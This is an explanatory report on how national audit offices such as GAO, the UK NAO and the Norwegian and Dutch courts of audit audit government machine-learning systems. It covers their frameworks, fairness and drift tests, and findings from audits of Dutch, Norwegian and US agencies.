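# How GAO and other supreme audit institutions audit artificial intelligence

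## What national audit offices do, and why machine learning is hard to audit

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a country's independent national audit office or court of audit. Its auditors examine how ministries and other public bodies spend public money and run their programmes, and they report outside the government, usually to the legislature. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the UK National Audit Office (NAO) and the French Cour des comptes are all SAIs. A ministry may also employ internal auditors, but they answer to the head of the ministry, whereas an SAI is separate from every body it audits.

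The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) is the world association of these offices, and nearly every SAI from a UN member country belongs to it, according to *What are SAIs*, by the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI). INTOSAI publishes standards and guidance that members can adopt or adapt, and some of its working groups now deal with AI.

### Legislatures, courts and boards

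GAO and the NAO work for a legislature. In this model, which grew up around the Westminster parliament, an independent agency attached to parliament audits the government's accounts and evaluates policy on parliament's behalf, according to *Overview of the different models of SAIs and focus on the jurisdictional model* in the *International Journal of Government Auditing*. The French Cour des comptes and its counterparts in much of southern Europe, francophone Africa and parts of Latin America are part of the judicial system, and their members pass judgment on how officials used public funds. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) says the main aim of this judicial work is to recover misused money for the treasury. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have a board that produces audit reports and submits them to parliament, much as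 the NAO does, so the Netherlands Court of Audit is a court mostly in name.

How an SAI is set up affects who reads its work. According to PEMPAL, a network of public finance officials, parliament does not automatically receive the auditors' reports where the SAI is a court modeled on the French one, but the court's president may choose to pass findings to the finance committee.

All of these offices need protection from the people they audit. The founding text on this is INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019), which delegates adopted in Lima in 1977 and INTOSAI has since republished. It concedes that no state institution can be absolutely independent of the state it belongs to. It calls instead for a constitutional guarantee of the office and its members, a separate budget, and freedom to choose what to audit.

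Under Britain's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011), the monarch appoints the head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, at the request of the House of Commons. The prime minister moves the motion but first needs the agreement of the chair of the Committee of Public Accounts. The appointment lasts ten years and nobody can hold it twice, so the holder has no reappointment to seek. The Act also makes the holder an officer of the House of Commons and not a servant of the Crown. The Comptroller decides whether, when and how many "value for money" examinations to carry out, according to NAO's *The Comptroller and Auditor General's powers* (2016). GAO has a little less freedom to choose its work. Its head, the Comptroller General, can start an evaluation on the office's own initiative but must also carry out those that either house of Congress orders or that a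 committee with jurisdiction requests.

### Types of audit

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) sorts audits into three main types. Financial auditors give an opinion on whether a body's accounts are free from material misstatement. Compliance auditors ask whether a body followed the laws, budget decisions and other rules that bind it. Performance auditors ask whether a programme is economical, efficient and effective, and what would improve it. The British "value for money" examination is a performance audit. Auditors often combine the types.

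IT audit applies to all of these. INTOSAI's *Guidance on Audit of Information Systems* (2019) defines it as an examination of the controls over computerised systems to find deviations from the criteria used in the financial, compliance or performance audit. A control is a procedure that keeps a system working as its owners intend. General controls protect the whole environment, for instance by limiting who can log in or change a program. Application controls act on single transactions, for instance by rejecting a tax return with no income on it.

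Auditors usually examine a government's AI in a performance or compliance audit that includes some IT auditing, according to Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office (*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*).

### From criterion to follow-up

INTOSAI's IT guidance gives automated tax assessment as an example of an information system. Taxpayers file online, a program built on the tax rules calculates what each owes, and the system sends demands and refunds. Auditors might want to know whether the program calculates these amounts correctly.

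Auditors first choose the criterion, the standard they will compare the evidence against. Here it is the tax code. Criteria can also come from professional standards, sound principles or good practice, but INTOSAI asks auditors to consider whether a criterion is relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and comparable with those used in similar audits. Comparability is hard to judge when nobody has done a similar audit.

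Auditors then gather evidence. They might read the program's specification, interview the officials who maintain it, and recalculate a sample of 1,000 assessments by hand. The evidence must be relevant, valid and reliable, and there must be enough of it to persuade a knowledgeable person.

This is the step where an SAI can compel access to information. If a US agency withholds a record, the Comptroller General can write to the agency's head, who has 20 days to respond. After that, GAO can report the refusal to the president, Congress and others, and after a further 20 days it can sue. The statute, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, also lets GAO subpoena people outside government for records it already has a right to access by law or agreement. But GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence, and the president or the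 budget director can block a suit by certifying that a record falls under certain exemptions and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

The NAO's right of access is simpler and in one respect narrower. For value-for-money work, Part II of the National Audit Act gives the Comptroller access at all reasonable times to the documents an examination reasonably requires, but only if the public bodies concerned have custody or control of them. If a private supplier built a department's software and kept design files that the department does not control, this right does not cover those files.

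Auditors reach a finding by comparing the evidence with the criterion. Suppose the program overcharged 40 of the 1,000 taxpayers in the sample. In a performance audit, the auditors also look for the cause, and they might trace all 40 errors to one line of code that leaves out a new allowance. They discuss their preliminary findings with the tax authority to check that they are sound. Knowing the cause, they can then recommend that the authority correct the line, find everyone else it affected, and repay those who were overcharged. At follow-up, the auditors check whether the authority has done so, and they can report again if it has done too little.

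GAO and the NAO cannot order an audited body to correct the problems they find. Under the Lima Declaration, the body has to comment on the findings within a set time and say what it has done about them, but the government remains "fully and solely responsible for its acts and omissions". Publication of the report, and questions from legislators who have read it, push a reluctant ministry to act. A court of audit can issue binding decisions, but its jurisdiction is over the officials who must account for public money, and ordering an official to repay a sum is different from ordering a redesign of software. In Britain, the *National Audit Act 1983* also bars the Comptroller from questioning the merits of a department's policy objectives. The NAO could examine whether a fraud-detection system finds fraud at reasonable cost, but not whether the department ought to be pursuing that kind of fraud.

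### Auditing AI and auditing with AI

Genaro-Moya and colleagues separate two questions for every SAI: which AI tools could help its own auditors, and how it should prepare to audit the AI that public services use. Much of the literature on AI and public audit is about the first question, which is outside the scope of this report.

Most of their examples show auditors using AI in their own work. Since 2017, Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has run a program named Alice that scans public tenders for irregularities. The Philippine audit office has a platform that searches millions of transactions for unusual ones, and Spain's has automated the reading of election invoices. When one of these tools raises a false alarm, the first effect is to waste an auditor's time. This report is about AI used by the agencies being audited, such as a model that a benefits agency or tax authority uses to decide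 whom to investigate. Its mistakes affect members of the public, and the auditors have to examine a system that somebody else built.

### Rules that people write and rules that come from data

Traditional algorithms produce results from rules that people put into them. Daniel Lambauer, formerly an executive director at the NAO, gives the example of the model that determined A-level results, the grades of British school-leavers, in the summer of 2020. He wrote that the basis of such algorithms is usually transparent and that public auditors are used to auditing them. Auditors who can read an algorithm's rules can also judge whether those rules are bad.

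A machine learning model is a program whose decision rules come from data. The tax authority, for example, might need to choose which returns to inspect. Officials could write a rule to inspect any return that claims more than 30 per cent of income as expenses. Or they could take 100,000 previously inspected returns, each labelled by whether the inspector found an error, and run a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the scores it gives the returns match the labels as closely as possible. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and many kinds of model have rules that can't be stated in a sentence.

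For a rule-based system, INTOSAI wants audit teams that understand how an organisation's processes map into "programming logic". An auditor of the tax calculator can compare its code with the statute, but the learned model has no code that sets out the rules in this way. Its behaviour comes from its training data, the past returns on which the developers build it, so the auditor has to examine those returns as well, including how they came to exist. If inspectors used to visit restaurants far more often than law firms, the records will hold many more known errors by restaurants. Beckstrom warns that a model built on data with disparities between groups will learn the disparities. The auditor also needs a different criterion. One wrong tax bill is a deviation from the law, but every model of this kind picks some correct returns, and the tax code does not say how many are too many.

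Test data are examples, perhaps 20,000 of the 100,000 returns, that the developers keep out of training so they can check how the model does on new cases. They guard against overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. An overfitted model might classify 97 per cent of its training returns correctly and 75 per cent of next year's. Beckstrom is right that performance figures come out too high when developers use the same data to build a model and to check it, but he describes overfitting as the result of this reuse, when strictly the reuse only hides it.

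Recalculation is one of an auditor's most dependable techniques, and it is enough to check the tax calculator. But an auditor who reruns the tax authority's test of a learned model on the same data will get the same figure, even if it overstates the model's performance. The auditor has to find out which returns were used for training and which for testing, or obtain new ones, and can do either only if the developers kept good records.

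Drift is change over time in the data a model receives, or in how well it performs. A model trained on tax returns from before a recession may do badly once thousands of people have changed jobs and their returns no longer resemble the old ones. Drift makes it harder for auditors to show that a control worked all year. INTOSAI's guidance has them test a sample of transactions, and lets them test fewer if they have good evidence about who can get into the system and who can change it. This is sensible for ordinary software, since a program that nobody has altered will treat a given case the same way in December as in January. But a learned model's accuracy may fall during the year even if nobody alters it, because the taxpayers have changed, so tight control over changes to the program is little evidence that the model stayed accurate. Drift also makes follow-up harder, since a model that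 the authority has repaired can go wrong again without anyone changing it.

A model is opaque when it is difficult to tell from its inner workings why it gave a particular result. Some models are much more opaque than others. Anyone can read a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, while a large neural network consists of a great many numbers that mean nothing individually. Lambauer observed that much of the progress in machine learning had come in models whose rules are difficult to understand or interrogate. GAO similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), its accountability framework for AI, that the inputs and operations of these systems "are not always visible".

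Auditors can still reach some findings about an opaque model. They can count whom it selects, and may discover that it picks taxpayers in one district twice as often as similar taxpayers elsewhere. But they have trouble explaining the cause, which a performance audit is supposed to do, and therefore trouble recommending a fix. With the tax calculator they could point to the faulty line of code, but with an opaque model they may be able to recommend only that the authority investigate, retrain the model or stop using it.

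### The position in early 2020

Auditors had some preparation for these problems. The 1977 Lima Declaration has a section on auditing "electronic data processing facilities", and INTOSAI endorsed its IT audit guidance in 2016 and revised it in 2019. Much of that guidance applies to learned models, which still run on servers, need access controls and have budgets, but it contains nothing on machine learning. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) makes the same criticism of SAIs' standards in general, which it says were developed "without having AI in mind".

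Auditors had also had few systems to practise on, because public bodies had adopted machine learning cautiously. Lambauer reported that the NAO was not finding many examples of it in decision-making, though he expected more. Beckstrom wrote that "limited guidance exists" for public auditors on how to audit such algorithms. He and data scientists from four other European audit offices wrote some and published it as a white paper before the end of the year.

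## The 2020 white paper by five European audit offices, and the audits that followed

The SAIs of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms* together. They drew on their audits of ordinary software projects, on pilot projects and audits involving machine learning, and on research, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the Bundesrechnungshof, the German audit office. The paper is for SAIs and individual auditors who know some quantitative methods but are not experts in machine learning, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British online library of AI standards. Its audit catalogue lists risks, audit questions and tests by stage of a model's life. Auditors can use an Excel workbook, called the helper tool, to put together a questionnaire for a particular audit.

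The paper appears to have been published in autumn 2020, but sources disagree about the exact date. GAO, which cites the paper in its own AI framework, gives 14 October, and the AI Standards Hub gives 24 November. Both dates are before GAO published its framework.

### Three risks, and what auditors need to know

The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, by Daniel Lambauer, describes three main risks from the white paper. One is that developers often concentrate on a numerical measure of performance, such as the share of cases a model classifies correctly, and neglect the law, transparency and fairness.

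Developers also rarely manage the process in which the model will run, and the officials who do may not tell them what they need. Suppose a benefits office can investigate 50 claims a week but doesn't tell the developers, who deliver a model that flags 500. Staff then have to sort the flags by hand, and the project adds to their work instead of saving them time.

The third risk is dependence on suppliers. Many public bodies can't build a model themselves, so they buy one without learning how to maintain it or check that it complies with the rules. This also makes auditing harder for the NAO, which has limited access to suppliers' files.

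Lambauer writes that auditors need a good grasp of the principles of machine learning, must understand common coding languages and be able to use suitable software, and should know the basics of cloud services, where many models run. Beckstrom thinks auditors can do without highly specialised knowledge if the agency has ample documentation and staff who understand the model. Both are right about different parts of the work. Auditors don't need technical skills to ask whether a project had a clear goal, but they have to be able to read a model's code if they want to rerun it.

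### The audit catalogue

Most of the questions below appear in the National Audit Office of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. The framework combines the catalogue with a later Dutch framework and sorts the questions by ethical principle instead of by stage.

Auditors start with governance. They ask whether the model has a clearly defined purpose, who is responsible for it, and whether the agency reassesses its risks at fixed intervals. If consultants built the model, Beckstrom would also ask whether anyone can maintain it after the consultants leave. Many of these questions resemble those in any other project audit, and auditors can answer them from plans, contracts and interviews.

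Auditors next ask where the data came from, whether the agency had a legal basis for using them, and whether they represent the people on whom the agency will use the model. An auditor could test whether the data are representative by comparing the two populations. If 5 per cent of the people in the training data are self-employed but 20 per cent of current claimants are, the model has had relatively few examples of self-employed people to learn from. Auditors also check that the developers processed training and test data separately and had enough data to make the split. In Europe, they must also ask about data minimisation, the EU data protection rule that an organisation should use only the personal data it needs. This rule is hard to apply to machine learning because developers often find out which data a model needs only by training it.

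Auditors examining model development want to know why the developers chose one kind of model over another, and whether they had evidence for their choice of hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. Good records, including well-commented code and a list of the hardware and software, let a skilled auditor repeat the development and check whether the results match. Beckstrom also suggests training other models for comparison. If a small decision tree catches nearly as much fraud as the agency's neural network, the agency has gained little by using a model that is harder to understand.

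Once a model is in production, auditors ask whether anyone monitors its output and retrains it when needed, and how it responds to faulty or manipulated data. They could recalculate its monthly error rate to look for drift. They also examine ordinary IT controls such as backups, logs, passwords and the approval of changes. If the model makes decisions automatically, they ask whether the people affected can demand that a human review their case.

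### A test for unequal treatment

Fairness has several definitions, and the Norwegian auditors prefer one based on groups because it is easy to calculate and to relate to discrimination law. For example, they might compare how many women and how many men a model wrongly selects for a check. An invented case shows why an overall score is not enough. A model looks for fraud among 2,200 benefit claimants in two groups of equal size.

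| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 50 | 150 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 80 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Honest people among those flagged | 38% | 65% |

The model correctly classifies 160 fraudulent claimants and 1,800 honest ones, so its accuracy is 1,960 out of 2,200, or 89 per cent. It also catches 80 per cent of the fraud in each group. A developer who reported only these figures would make the model look even-handed, but the false-positive rate, the share of honest people wrongly flagged, is three times as high in group B. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a useless model that flagged nobody would score 91 per cent by correctly classifying all 2,000 honest claimants.

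These numbers are harder to get in a real audit. The agency usually investigates only the people the model flags, so it does not know how many of the others are honest. It would have to investigate a random sample of them to find out. It also needs to know who belongs to which group, but it may not have that information or may be unsure whether it can legally use it.

Removing the sensitive information from the model doesn't solve the problem, because other data can stand in for it. The Norwegian auditors give the example of vocational education, which is related to gender. This also affects counterfactual tests, in which an auditor changes only a person's recorded gender and sees whether the result changes. The result might stay the same even if the model still treats men and women differently through their education.

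A model also usually can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Suppose group B had 200 fraudulent claimants instead of 100, and in both groups the model caught 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the honest people. Honest people would then make up 38 per cent of those flagged in A but 24 per cent in B, so a flag would be less reliable for people in A. Auditors therefore have to judge which kind of equality matters for the programme.

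### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Algorithms were already a political issue in the Netherlands. In February 2020, a court had ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a fraud detection system, violated citizens' privacy. The Netherlands Court of Audit recounts the ruling in its January 2021 report, *Understanding algorithms*, and published its own framework with the report.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) reported that most of the algorithms the Dutch government used were relatively simple and did things like send letters or make a first selection of benefit applications. The white paper is about machine learning, so it did not fit many of them well. The Dutch framework also covers simple rule-based systems. The auditors concluded that the government recognised the importance of privacy but took little account of ethics and put its own interests ahead of citizens' interests.

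The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) used the framework as its audit criterion. The court chose algorithms that were in current use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses and carried a high risk of irresponsible use. It also chose different types of algorithm from different fields of government. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

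| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether applicants are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to registration numbers | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks the regularity of benefit payments | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
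| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | Failed: no agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed: same gap with the supplier, and no independent check that the algorithm worked |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps award COVID-19 support to businesses | Failed: weak IT general controls |
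| Tax authority's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Failed: weak IT general controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT general controls |

The most common problem, found at six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This had little to do with AI, and auditors could have found it with INTOSAI's general guidance on IT audit. The findings on bias are closer to the white paper's concerns, but they are about missing checks. The auditors reported that the police did not check their forecasting system for bias, not that the system was biased.

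They recommended that ministers write down and monitor agreements with suppliers, fix the IT controls, and check regularly for bias. They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, and its staff then had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed at odds with the state secretary's intentions. It asked the responsible minister to press both organisations.

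In October 2024 the same office counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, and found that about half had no proper risk assessment, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5 per cent were in the government's public register of algorithms.

### Norway's audit of central government

The National Audit Office of Norway combined the white paper with the Dutch framework for its broad performance audit, *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024). The auditors first wrote to 214 agencies, state-owned companies and health trusts (which run Norway's hospitals), and 194 replied. Fewer than half had any experience of developing or using AI, even though the auditors' definition included simple software robots. The auditors then surveyed the people responsible for the systems and received details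 of 189 of the roughly 300 that agencies had reported. More than half of the 189 used only simple models.

The survey showed that agencies paid more attention to security and privacy than to equal treatment and transparency. More than 60 per cent had used written guidelines on data processing and on building in privacy. Fewer than half of the agencies whose AI used personal data had guidelines on testing its output for bias.

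The auditors chose four systems for a closer look. The tax administration used one to select tax deductions for inspection, the labour inspectorate used one to choose which businesses to visit, and the public service pension fund used one to check pension payments. The fourth was a microscope at St. Olavs Hospital with built-in AI that classified cells for cancer diagnosis. The auditors rated each system low, medium or high on each question, scored these ratings as 0, 0.5 and 1, and expressed the total for each ethical principle as a percentage of the maximum. Five highs, three mediums and two lows on ten questions would give 65 per cent. They called the result a level of activity, because a low rating may be good enough for a system to which a requirement hardly applies.

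The systems brought benefits. After the tax administration began using its model, a larger share of the deductions it inspected turned out to be wrong, and the inspections recovered more money on average. But Riksrevisjonen's *Bruk av kunstig intelligens i staten* (2024), the full report in Norwegian, lists many gaps in the three systems that agencies had built themselves. The agencies had assessed the risks of their data platforms but not of the models. They had set no performance target for a model to meet before use, and had not recorded why they picked one model over others. None had documented tests of whether the training data were representative. The tax administration tested whether its model worked equally well for different kinds of deduction, but not for different groups of people. The hospital's microscope came from a supplier, and nobody could say what data the supplier had trained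 it on.

The agencies replied that everyone went through the same calculation and that a human always made the decision. The auditors answered that discrimination is also possible when AI only supports a decision, and they were right. In the invented fraud case, a human investigator could clear all 150 honest people flagged in group B, but they would still have been investigated, compared with 50 honest people in group A.

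The auditors directed their formal criticism at the digitalisation ministry, which they thought had done too little to coordinate AI across government. They called this "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism. They recommended that the ministry help agencies with shared infrastructure, clearer interpretations of the law and practical guidance on ethics. The minister promised to follow up the recommendations with other ministries.

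### Checking documents and testing models

The Norwegian auditors largely inspected paperwork and did not examine the AI models themselves, as they acknowledge. They used only the questions they could answer from documents and interviews, and left out those that required reviewing program code. Riksrevisjonen therefore states that it can judge whether an agency has a documented process for responsible AI, but not whether a system breaches one of the principles in practice.

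The auditors read project files, including some extracts close to the code, and sent the developers written questions where the files had gaps. They also collected risk guidelines from 21 agencies and checked whether these covered problems such as bias and drift. But they did not rerun the four models or measure error rates for different groups. In the published summary of their 2022 audit, the Dutch auditors likewise describe their method as an assessment against their framework and mention no tests of their own on a model.

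This kind of audit is still worth doing. Auditors can tell from the files if an agency has never compared its model's errors across groups, in which case the agency can hardly claim to know that the model is fair. In the invented case, the auditors would find a report of 89 per cent accuracy with no breakdown by group, and would recommend one. But they would not learn that the false-positive rate in group B was 15 per cent, and if the agency had done the breakdown badly, they might well accept its figures. The white paper suggests tests that would settle such questions, but an SAI needs data, computing power and people who can program to run them.

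### Later versions of the catalogue

The Norwegian auditors say the five offices updated the white paper in 2023, but do not say what changed. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has since joined the work. It already belonged to the same data analytics group as the five offices, and the group's members take turns hosting monthly meetings, according to the court's *Seinc and Setid promote international debate on the use of AI*.

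The National Audit Office (NAO) describes the six offices' catalogue and helper tool in *AI auditing tool*. It gives no date for them, but the Norwegian auditors still credited only the five European offices in September 2024, so the version with Brazil is probably more recent. That version covers governance, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, control of changes, and monitoring in live use. The NAO doesn't say which parts are new, but control of changes and monitoring are not, since the Norwegian auditors were already asking about them in 2024.

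The NAO now presents the catalogue as a guide for the bodies it audits as well as for auditors. Lambauer had already written that the first version gave these bodies "fair warning" of what auditors would look for. The new version goes further, with checklists of what an agency should do at each stage and a tool for collecting evidence that it has done so. Agencies that use it should have better records to show their auditors, though the auditors will still have to decide how far to trust those records. None of the European SAIs that wrote the catalogue was among the 12 that SAI Israel (2026) lists as participants in the European parallel audit of AI, which ended in March 2026.

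## GAO's AI Accountability Framework and how it has been used

GAO started work on its own framework in February 2020 and published it in June 2021, less than a year after the white paper. By then the Department of Defense had adopted five principles for AI, and a presidential order of December 2020 had given other agencies nine. But GAO found little information on how agencies would apply these principles in a way outsiders could audit. Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist at the time, told FedScoop that only independent verification could show that an agency's AI was not biased.

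### How GAO chose the practices

GAO's staff held 34 interviews, including with officials from 15 federal agencies and inspectors general (the agencies' internal watchdogs). They also read 68 publications. Of these, 58 came from a search of work published between January 2013 and the summer of 2020, and experts recommended the other ten.

On 9 and 10 September 2020, the Comptroller General brought together 23 experts from 20 organisations, including federal and state auditors, academics, employees of Google and IBM, and a technologist from the American Civil Liberties Union. They discussed which criteria auditors could use, what evidence they could collect and how to test for bias. One participant suggested looking at how an agency handles appeals against an AI system's decisions, which any auditor could check. Another said that their organisation took five years to resolve disputes.

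GAO then listed the practices that its sources mentioned. It called a practice "key" only when two or more sources had independently stressed its importance. Staff also used their own judgment and sent a draft to the forum's participants for comment.

The two-source rule keeps out ideas that only one person holds, but two experts can agree on a practice that nobody has tested. GAO did not study whether agencies that follow these practices have more accurate or fairer systems as a result. GAO describes the validation as independent, but many of the people who checked the draft had supplied material for it.

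GAO also tied the practices to two sets of standards that federal auditors already knew. The *Government Auditing Standards*, or Yellow Book, cover how auditors do their work and what counts as evidence. The *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, or Green Book, cover how managers should set objectives, manage risks and correct problems. GAO based its audit procedures on the Yellow Book's types of evidence, so even auditors new to machine learning will know the steps for almost every practice, which are to collect documents, review them and interview the people involved.

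### The 31 key practices

| Principle | Applies to | Key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The organisation | 1.1 clear goals; 1.2 roles and responsibilities; 1.3 values; 1.4 workforce; 1.5 stakeholder involvement; 1.6 risk management |
| Governance | The system | 1.7 specifications; 1.8 compliance; 1.9 transparency |
| Data | Model development | 2.1 sources; 2.2 reliability; 2.3 categorisation; 2.4 variable selection; 2.5 enhancement |
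| Data | System operation | 2.6 dependency; 2.7 bias; 2.8 security and privacy |
| Performance | Each component | 3.1 documentation; 3.2 metrics; 3.3 assessment; 3.4 outputs |
| Performance | The whole system | 3.5 documentation; 3.6 metrics; 3.7 assessment; 3.8 bias; 3.9 human supervision |
| Monitoring | Continuing performance | 4.1 planning; 4.2 drift; 4.3 traceability |
| Monitoring | Continued or wider use | 4.4 ongoing assessment; 4.5 scaling |

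In the framework, categorisation includes how developers divide data into training and test sets. Enhancement covers artificial data and values that developers filled in where records had gaps. Dependency concerns systems that combine several data streams, which may be related in unexpected ways. Scaling concerns whether a system that works in one place will work in another, such as a second hospital with different patients.

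The framework's 31 practices overlap slightly. Practices 3.2 and 3.6 have identical wording, but 3.2 applies to the parts of a system and 3.6 to the whole. GAO separates them because a system can fail even when each part passes its own tests.

GAO says that not every practice applies to every system, and it does not specify what level of performance is acceptable.

### Drift, from criterion to finding

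Under practice 4.2, for example, an auditor would check whether an agency has established how much drift it will accept. GAO distinguishes data drift, a change in the input data, from model drift, a change in how those data relate to the outcome the model predicts. For a model that picks tax returns to inspect, data drift might be a rise in the share of self-employed taxpayers from 10 to 18 per cent. Model drift might occur after a new law permits a deduction that used to be an error. Returns claiming it would now usually be correct, but the model would keep picking them.

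The auditor asks whether the agency has set an acceptable range, whether it based the range on a risk assessment, and how it would detect drift outside the range. To find out, the auditor collects the monitoring plan, reviews the statistical tests behind it, and interviews developers, engineers and managers.

Suppose the plan says only that staff will check the model "regularly". When the agency introduced the model, 40 of every 100 returns it picked contained an error. According to the logs, this fell to 38, then 34, then 29. Nobody retrained the model because the agency had not decided how large a fall was too large. The auditor could report that the agency had set no acceptable range and so let the model's results worsen until 71 of every 100 inspections found nothing wrong. The auditor would recommend that the agency set a range and retrain the model when its results fall outside it.

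But if the plan had said to retrain the model once the figure fell below 25, the agency would have had a range and stayed within it, and the auditor would have had to argue that 25 was too low. GAO left such thresholds out because they depend on what a system is for. That is reasonable, but it leaves each audit team to make the hardest judgment itself.

### What GAO took from abroad

GAO lists three foreign governments' frameworks in a table: Canada's directive on automated decisions, Singapore's model framework for AI governance, and guidance from the UK's data protection regulator. The white paper is missing from the table, which is odd because the table is supposed to cover auditing frameworks as well.

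GAO did, however, list the white paper in its bibliography and cite it in four footnotes, all on technical points. These cover the warning that unrepresentative data can produce biased results, two explanations of overfitting, and the suggestion that agencies test accuracy separately for each demographic group. GAO does not cite it when discussing governance or monitoring. Its advice on acceptable drift comes partly from the UK regulator, and its account of human supervision from Singapore.

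No foreign SAI was on the list of forum participants. The participants based outside the United States worked for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris, the Responsible AI Institute in Montreal and Mozilla in Ottawa. GAO's literature search had ended before the white paper came out, so GAO must have found the paper some other way. This suggests that GAO consulted the white paper for particular points rather than as a model.

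### Differences from the white paper

Like the five European offices, GAO wrote for auditors, but it also intended its framework for the managers who run AI systems. Dennis Mayo, a GAO scientist who worked on the framework, named both groups when he recommended it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was preparing its own framework for AI risk.

GAO's framework goes into less technical depth than the European catalogue. Auditors can collect a model and its code and run test cases through the model (practice 3.3), and they can run statistics on samples of the training data (practice 2.2), but the framework gives little detail on how to do either. The catalogue includes more steps for auditors who can program, such as repeating the developers' work.

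European auditors can use data protection law as a criterion, while GAO wrote in 2021 that federal law specific to AI was "largely still under development". GAO therefore has auditors find out which existing laws apply, and names privacy and discrimination law as likely ones. It also asks whether data are "adequate, relevant, and not excessive", which is close to the European rule on data minimisation. An agency that fails this test has broken the law in Europe, but in the United States it has departed from good practice, unless a law such as the Privacy Act also applies.

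GAO does not choose a definition of fairness. A forum participant suggested judging a system against the audited agency's own definition of bias, which is convenient for the auditor but lets the agency pick one that is easy to meet. GAO's example of a test, comparing accuracy between groups, can miss a problem. Suppose a model screens two groups, each with 1,000 honest claimants and 100 fraudulent ones. In the first group, it wrongly flags 20 honest people and misses 80 fraudulent ones. In the second, it wrongly flags 100 honest people and misses no fraudulent ones. It makes 100 mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 91 per cent in both, but its false-positive rate is 2 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second. An auditor asking GAO's broader question, whether a system performs differently for different populations, would catch this if they thought to compare false positives.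 The Norwegian auditors' approach leads to that comparison more directly.

Agencies often lack data on race or sex, which is a problem for both texts. Forum participants told GAO that some organisations prefer not to collect such data because they fear it will expose them to discrimination claims. One participant suggested estimating the probability of a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. An auditor could use these estimates to look for large differences between groups, but not to determine what happened to any one person.

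### The review of Homeland Security

GAO first tried to apply the framework in its review of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published in February 2024, GAO director Candice Wright told Federal News Network. The department's public inventory for 2022 listed 21 uses of AI, two of them for cybersecurity, and GAO planned to examine both. In July 2023, after interviews and document requests, staff at the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that one of the two was not AI. The office that compiled the inventory had included it under a broad legal definition without doing its own check.

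That left a tool called Automated PII Detection (PII stands for personally identifiable information). Companies and governments send CISA technical details of cyber threats, which it shares with others. These reports sometimes contain names or email addresses unrelated to the threat. The tool flags such information, and an analyst decides whether to remove it.

GAO assessed the tool against 11 of the 31 practices, drawn from all four principles. It chose practices that were relevant to the tool and suited an early stage of AI adoption.

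| Key practice | Implemented | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Clear goals | Mostly | Goals were clear, but CISA had no measure of timeliness |
| 1.2 Roles and responsibilities | Partially | CISA had defined only general roles, in one subdivision |
| 1.5 Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA consulted other agencies and outside groups |
| 1.7 Specifications | Fully | CISA documented them and linked them to its goals |
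| 1.8 Compliance | Fully | DHS carried out privacy reviews |
| 2.1 Sources | Not | CISA had no record of the data behind the tool |
| 2.2 Reliability | Not | Officials knew of no assessment of those data |
| 3.1 Component documentation | Mostly | CISA had not documented how it optimised the tool |
| 3.5 System documentation | Minimally | CISA had no record of test methods from before deployment |
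| 3.9 Human supervision | Fully | Analysts had written procedures |
| 4.1 Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the larger system but not the tool |

GAO used the label "fully" generously, applying it when an agency had "fully or largely" addressed the questions under a practice. The selection of practices was also fairly lenient. It left out drift, although DHS had first developed the tool in 2015, and bias, although software that recognises names might do worse with unfamiliar ones.

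A senior DHS official objected that the department had followed its existing acquisition rules, which did not require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. This is a fair objection to using GAO's framework as the criterion, because the framework does not bind agencies. GAO replied that the tool had changed as recently as May 2022 and that the department's own AI strategy required continual performance checks. The second point is stronger because DHS set that requirement itself.

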